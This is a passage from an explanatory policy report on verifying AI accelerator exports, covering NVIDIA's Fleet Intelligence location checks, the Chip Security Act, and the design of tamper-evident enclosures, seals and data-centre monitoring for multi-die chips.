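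Installing NVIDIA's monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the software for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

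NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, and less than a quarter of the smuggling estimate Tavenner cites. The requirement should raise the total, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who don't comply.

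How the delay is measured matters because a signature does not make a reading true. CafeF reports that the signed data include the network delay. If the customer's server measures this delay and the GPU merely signs the result, a dishonest customer could change the number before it is signed. A landmark avoids this problem by timing the reply with its own clock. Until NVIDIA explains who measures the delay, Fleet Intelligence should not be considered as secure as the landmark method. Feldgoise and his colleagues thought that inventory software in general was not secure enough.

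TecnoAndroid also reports that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This limit seems to come from the service, since the H100 in the demonstration is a Hopper GPU and could sign its replies. Each Blackwell GPU appears to software as a single device, so Fleet Intelligence presumably gives its two compute dies one location. That is reasonable for an intact package, but a single location would not by itself reveal that someone had separated the dies.

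### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a location check or another safeguard against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, who claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions:

- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require covered chips in foreign countries to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, and the technique must already be feasible when the Act becomes law.
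- The mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits at the customer's site also count.
- Commerce must issue a reporting rule within the same year. Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would also have to report evidence of tampering.
- Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, but it could decide not to.

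If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could begin as late as December 2027 and any stronger one in December 2030. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman criticises the longer deadlines, and also the word "periodic", because a customer who knows when inspectors are coming can move evidence beforehand.

These terms specify a result but not how the hardware should achieve it. A company could apparently comply with timed replies from one die without binding the other dies to it. If Commerce wanted a stronger link between the key and every compute die, it would probably have to require it in the later stage, since Petrie and Aarne expect new hardware to take one to four years.

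By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had made minimal changes, but the final text was not yet public. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

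Eastland says the Act requires a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Fleet Intelligence might satisfy it even if the software did not meet CSET's security standard.

### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main complaint has been that tracking may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which has NVIDIA as a member, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, claims that NVIDIA representatives told him privately that they could do it but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is completely infeasible, though reporting a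 location is easier than proving it to someone who distrusts the owner.

Accelerators that are switched off cannot respond to a location check. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, acknowledges that delay measurements reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Investigators may also use physical trackers. I-Connect007 cites five people in the server supply chain who knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. Dell said it was unaware of any such US government programme. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, points out that companies can use on-site audits for data centres that keep their accelerators off the internet.

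Stolen keys are a harder problem, because someone could use an extracted key to sign replies from a permitted country while the accelerator ran in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by its hardware fingerprint. But each run of their H200 test took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1% would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to a distance of 2,900 kilometres. A practical system would have to time much shorter parts of the test or find another way to link the fingerprint to the signed reply. For now, location verification depends on how well the package protects its keys.

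*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking would also create new security holes, because attackers could fake the signals, route them through other servers or use the data to find sensitive sites. The rerouting argument is weak if replies are properly timed, since a detour makes the accelerator seem farther away. The danger of collecting locations in one place is more serious. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies would keep the data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March 2026 text seems to go further, because failure to confirm a chip's status could also trigger a report. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the Act to the defence bill has limited debate on such questions.

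Estimates of the cost of location verification vary widely, but even the higher ones are small compared with the price of the hardware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study that the later proposal of the same name builds on, put the cost of setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Across a million accelerators, the higher total is $12.50 each per year. Renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could lower the cost. Neither estimate includes what customers would spend on changing their networks or investigating false alarms, and Hoefer expects law-abiding companies to bear most of that burden.

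Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that report to an American company. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's processors, and NVIDIA responded that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer notes that delay measurements need neither, but *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips could eventually slow down or stop working after failed checks, which is close to what these customers fear. The system would be easier to accept if measurement were kept separate from any power to disable the accelerator and customers could inspect the code. However, that separation would let a smuggler who ignored the checks keep using the accelerator until someone found it.

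## Can a package of several dies be made tamper-evident?

Location checks and usage reports are worth little if an accelerator's owner can open the package, copy the key inside and close it again undetected. Security companies have protected small devices against this for decades. An accelerator is harder to protect because it gives off much more heat, has many more connections, and contains dies that several companies handle before anyone can seal them in.

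### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open or alter. Tamper-evident hardware may be easier to open, but opening it leaves a sign that an inspector or a remote verifier can detect. Tamper-responding hardware has sensors that detect tampering attempts and trigger a reaction, usually erasing the keys or disabling the device. One product can have all three properties.

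The property a government needs depends on what it wants the hardware to do. The table's row on location is an inference from Scher and Thiergart's warning that someone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location. The other rows follow Petrie and Aarne.

| Use | Protection needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on past use, with inspectors allowed on site | Tamper evidence | Inspectors can investigate opened units and reject their reports |
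| Remote location checks | Resistance to key theft, and loss of the key if someone opens the unit | A distant server cannot see a broken seal, and a stolen key would still work |
| Enforced limits on future use | A response that disables the accelerator | An owner who openly breaks an agreement does not mind leaving evidence |
| Protection of secret data, such as a model | A response that erases data and keys | Evidence would come after the theft |

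FlexHEG's secure enclosure would surround the AI chip, all its memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne argue that, for verification, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident. Training a frontier model takes a large number of accelerators, so a government that wanted to cheat secretly would have to open many enclosures. Inspectors would probably find some of the opened ones, and that risk should deter the government. This reasoning holds only if inspectors can visit and the government fears being caught.

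The number of enclosures that counts as "many" depends on the agreement. The 2025 draft treaty sets a threshold of 16 H100s. An inspector would need to check about 16,000 seals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 17 altered accelerators among 100,000. At a minute per seal, that would take about 270 hours, which is slow but possible because reading a seal does not damage the accelerator.

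The gap between inspections is a bigger weakness, since an owner could open the enclosures the day after a visit and finish a training run before the next one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send frequent signed "all OK" messages, and inspectors would investigate any unit that stopped. This would reveal tampering much sooner, but the enclosure would need sensors as well as a seal.

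Where tamper evidence is enough, false alarms are a reason to prefer it to a response that disables the accelerator. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures gave a false alarm each year. A tamper-evident system would need 100 extra inspections, while a system that permanently disabled accelerators would destroy 100 working units, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Customers may also fear that a foreign government could trigger the disabling response. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

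### Meshes, covers, sensors and seals

A conductive mesh is a pattern of thin wires that winds back and forth through the wall of an enclosure. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a hole or a broken wire changes the result. The circuit can react within milliseconds, but it needs a battery to keep working when someone disconnects the power.

Some covers avoid the battery by using the mesh as a physical unclonable function (PUF), with a key derived from the small electrical differences between covers. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the cover works like this:

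1. When the device starts, the circuit measures the cover and calculates the key.
2. The device uses the key to decrypt information it needs.
3. The circuit then switches to monitoring the cover, and erases the key and the decrypted information if the measurements change.

If someone cuts through the cover while the power is off, the next measurement gives the wrong key. An ordinary PUF on a die can identify that die but does not protect the circuits around it this way.

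Petrie and Aarne note that if the key only decrypts firmware, an attacker who obtains that firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee, can use it on every opened unit. For verification, it is better to use the key to encrypt each accelerator's own signing key. An opened accelerator could then still compute, but it could no longer sign reports, and a remote verifier would notice. Deriving the key may take seconds, so the cover also needs faster sensors to detect tampering while the device is running.

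Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual voltages or sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, so that an attacker cannot defeat the whole system by disabling one of them.

Radio can protect a larger space. *Anti-Tamper Radio* tested a system that monitors radio signals inside a closed metal case, because inserting an object changes those signals. Under ideal conditions, the system detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they had gone 16 millimetres into the case. In a running 19-inch server, a needle had to be 1 millimetre thick and 40 millimetres into the case before the system detected it reliably. That may be good enough for a server, but an accelerator package is only a few millimetres thick. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the tests used only metal probes.

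The simplest method is a seal that an inspector checks, such as a label or lock that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a mark. Inspectors already use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would still be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, especially if inspectors combined several methods. Because a seal sends no signal, someone would have to inspect it before a company could report tampering, as the Chip Security Act would require.

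### Hardware security modules as a precedent

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them inside a protected casing. Banks use HSMs to protect payments. The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. Level 2 requires a feature that shows evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating. Level 3 adds a response when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect an attempt to get in from any direction and to erase its secrets in response.

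When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices certified to Level 4. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that takes months of expert work on each unit might yield one secret key but could not be repeated on thousands of accelerators.

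IBM's devices are plug-in cards. A standard PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts to a card, while a Blackwell B200 can use 1,200 watts, 16 times that limit. Size is less of a problem, because one accelerator package would fit on such a card, though a board with eight would not. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists two other differences: a GPU's connections may be more numerous or delicate, and its high temperatures may affect the calibration of tamper sensors.

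*Private Machines*, HashiCorp's page about a business partner, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4. This suggests that a protected boundary can enclose a whole server. However, the page is promotional, and this server may produce less heat than one full of accelerators.

The makers of Level 4 devices publish little about how their tamper protection works. This secrecy may slow attackers, but it would be a problem for an international agreement in which each side has to check that the other has not hidden a weakness. A flexHEG enclosure would have to be just as secure even with its design made public.

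### Three places to draw the boundary

An enclosure can surround one die, a package, or a whole board or server. The table compares these options. Its entries on power and thermal expansion come from calculations explained below it, not from tests of enclosures.

| | One die | Whole package | Board or server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | The die's circuits and caches | All dies, the links between them and the HBM | Several packages, their power regulators and usually the CPU |
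| Outside | Other dies, the links to them and the HBM | Power regulators, the CPU and other accelerators | Network cables and the incoming power supply |
| Heat | All the die's heat passes through a very thin layer | Up to 1,200 watts for a B200 | 9,600 watts for eight B200s |
| Power delivery | Through tiny contacts on the die | About 1,500 amperes through the underside | About 200 amperes through a few cables |
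| Thermal expansion | Small if the mesh is part of the die | Tens of micrometres between a copper lid and the silicon | Small effect, because the case need not touch the chips |
| Repair | Nobody normally replaces a single die | A technician can replace the package unopened | Many repairs require opening the enclosure |

A boundary around one die leaves data exposed when it crosses to another. The accelerator would have to encrypt that data, and by the earlier estimate, encrypting the link between Blackwell's two dies would take computing power equal to 38% of an H100. A boundary around the whole package makes this encryption unnecessary because both dies and the memory are inside it.

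Connections between packages are easier to encrypt than those between dies inside a package because they carry less data. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. If so, those links can run outside a seal without revealing their data. Encryption does not show whether someone has altered a chip at either end, so each package would still need protection against tampering.

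#### Heat

If the boundary lies between the chip and its cooler, all the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is:

*temperature difference = heat ÷ area × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity*

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues used this formula in their 2024 report for a 700-watt die of 820 square millimetres under 2 centimetres of copper. The temperature difference across the copper is about 42 °C, so the die would reach 62 °C if the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C. The other rows apply the formula to a Blackwell, assuming that 1,200 watts flow evenly from 1,600 square millimetres of silicon.

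| Layer between chip and cooler | Temperature difference |
|---|---|
| 2 cm of copper, 700-watt die | 42 °C |
| 2 cm of copper, Blackwell | 37 °C |
| 1 mm of copper, Blackwell | 2 °C |
| 0.1 mm of ordinary plastic, Blackwell | 300 °C |

A copper lid would conduct enough heat, but an ordinary plastic film with a mesh inside it would not. The mesh would have to use a material that conducts heat much better, or the enclosure would have to include the cooler. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chips, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio sensors. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

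#### Power and expansion

A chip's circuits run at less than 1 volt, so a package that draws 1,200 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,500 amperes, which enter through a large number of contacts on its underside. A mesh over the underside would have to leave gaps for all of these contacts and for the data connections. A server can take in power at about 48 volts, so eight B200s need only 200 amperes, which a few cables through the wall of its enclosure can carry.

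The regulators that lower the voltage normally sit on the board. If the tamper-evident enclosure covers only the package, the regulators are outside it, and someone could interfere with the power supply to make the chip malfunction. The package would therefore need its own voltage sensors.

Materials also expand at different rates when heated. If a package 60 millimetres wide warms by 60 °C, a copper lid of that width grows by about 60 micrometres, but silicon of the same width grows by only about 10. A mesh attached to both has to survive this movement each time the accelerator heats and cools. A PUF cover must also produce the same key when hot and when cold. A cover that is too sensitive would lock out honest owners, but making it tolerate large changes might let a small hole go undetected.

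#### Repair

Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but someone has to open them more often. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight has a 34% chance of at least one failure in that time, and a rack with 72 has a 98% chance. Opening a large enclosure also gives an attacker access to many accelerators at once.

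Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed system could keep working after a few failures. Spares would be easier to use in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip passes data to its neighbours. Without spares, technicians would have to open the enclosure for repairs, and they would need a procedure that prevents anyone from using a repair as cover for tampering. An inspector could watch the repair, record the replaced parts and apply a new seal.

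A tamper-evident boundary around the package looks best for a new accelerator, because it protects the connections that are hardest to encrypt and stays closed during most repairs. For existing accelerators, a boundary around the server is more practical. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining layers where possible, because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools close to the chip.

### Does advanced packaging help?

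Advanced packaging makes some connections very hard to reach. The vertical connections between stacked dies in AMD's MI300X and the silicon bridges in a CoWoS-L package are buried under other silicon. Anyone trying to measure or replace them would probably have to cut through a working die or separate a bond that has no solder to melt, and could easily destroy the accelerator.

This is tamper resistance, which does not by itself provide evidence of tampering. A skilled laboratory might damage only an unimportant part of a die and then replace the lid. The accelerator would still work, and the damage would be invisible from outside. The packager would have to add a mesh, a PUF cover or a seal to make the intrusion detectable.

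Splitting a processor into several dies also exposes connections that used to be inside one. An H100 with five memory stacks has five links between its compute die and its memory, and a Blackwell has eight memory links plus one between its compute dies. When dies sit side by side, an attacker can reach the wires between them more easily than wires within a die, and can remove a soldered die more easily than one in a bonded stack. Advanced packaging therefore helps against tampering most in 3D stacks, and less in the 2.5D packages that most accelerators use.

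An enclosure also cannot protect against a die that was altered before the packager sealed it in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The dangers listed in the survey include the replacement of a die during packaging, which an update cannot correct once the accelerator is in use.

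### Who applies the seal?

The earlier someone applies a seal, the less of the package's history other evidence has to cover. The published proposals don't specify when to apply the seal, so the options in the table are inferred from the supply chain.

| Who seals | What the seal protects from then on | What other evidence must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The packager, after the final test | The package during board assembly, transport and use | The dies and memory up to the final test |
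| The contract manufacturer | The board or server during transport and use | The packaging, the journey to the manufacturer and the board assembly |
| An export inspector | The unit from export onwards | Everything before export |
| Inspectors at the data centre | The installed server | Everything before installation |

Sealing by the packager gives the most protection, but a government then has to trust that packager, which is also in the best position to substitute a die. The packager may need to open a package to investigate a fault or replace a part. It should therefore apply the seal after the final test, and any later rework should void the old seal in the records and require a new test.

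The United States already inspects every H200 before export to China, so inspectors could apply seals then. The seals would show whether someone had opened a unit after export. A Chinese buyer might worry that the inspectors had altered the accelerator before sealing it. Under an agreement between rivals, representatives of both sides could watch the sealing and each add their own seal.

Whoever applies the seal should first check the contents. They could compare the dies' keys with the assembly record, scan a random sample of packages and enter the seal's number in the registry. With a PUF cover, they could also register the enclosure's public key, so that later signatures would link the sealed unit to the dies on record. An intact seal would then indicate that the contents had not changed since these checks, but it would not reveal any mistake in them.

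Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' 2024 report adds that every party would need confidence in the supply chain for the enclosures, and suggests random inspections. An attacker who could buy genuine blank seals or covers could easily replace a broken one, so the registry would also need to account for unused and damaged stock.

### Moving the boundary to the building

Some researchers avoid the problem of sealed packages by protecting the whole data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes combining chip attestation with verifiable entry controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, relies on guards, access controls and wiring inspections, so inspectors would not have to examine the silicon in depth.

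Cankaya and colleagues describe one such system in more detail. Devices on every cable entering or leaving the data centre would hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later choose some hashes and ask the owner to reproduce the matching work in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let the owner check that only hashes reached the verifier. Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other.

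The cost seems manageable. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They expect that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

This design is meant to stop the owner from secretly sending the result of a hidden calculation out through the monitored cables. It does not directly prevent the calculation itself, and it depends on guards to make sure the result has no other way out. It also provides no information about an accelerator that has left the building, so a government worried about smuggling would still need a registry and accelerators that protect their own keys.

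### How soon could existing accelerators have enclosures?

Proposed timelines for adding tamper evidence to existing accelerators are fairly short. Petrie and Aarne want a solution ready for use within one to three years. Their project would first study how data centres handle security and maintenance, then test seals, locks and cameras under realistic conditions. An independent team would try to defeat the resulting solution. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted.

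A complete system with tamper response would take longer. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a prototype that works in a realistic environment. The chip industry would then have to develop the prototype into a product. Building fuses into a chip so that it can permanently disable itself also requires a new chip design, but a circuit that damages the chip with excess voltage could be added to existing accelerators.

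Public test results are still scarce. The proof of concept that accompanied the 2024 flexHEG report cost less than $5,000 per unit, but its developers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes enclosures for AI hardware that a company called TamperSec is developing. The advertisement claims that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but gives no supporting measurements.

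Mehmet (2025) tested a destructive tamper response on an NVIDIA P100, a much older GPU, with mixed results (*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, conference talk). The experiments tested ways to destroy the chip, but not the sensors that would have to trigger its destruction.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of a tamper-evident enclosure around a Blackwell or MI300X. Seals and cameras on ordinary servers need no change to the package, so inspectors could start using them sooner. They would work best in a data centre whose owner allows regular visits and has an inspector present whenever a technician opens a sealed server.
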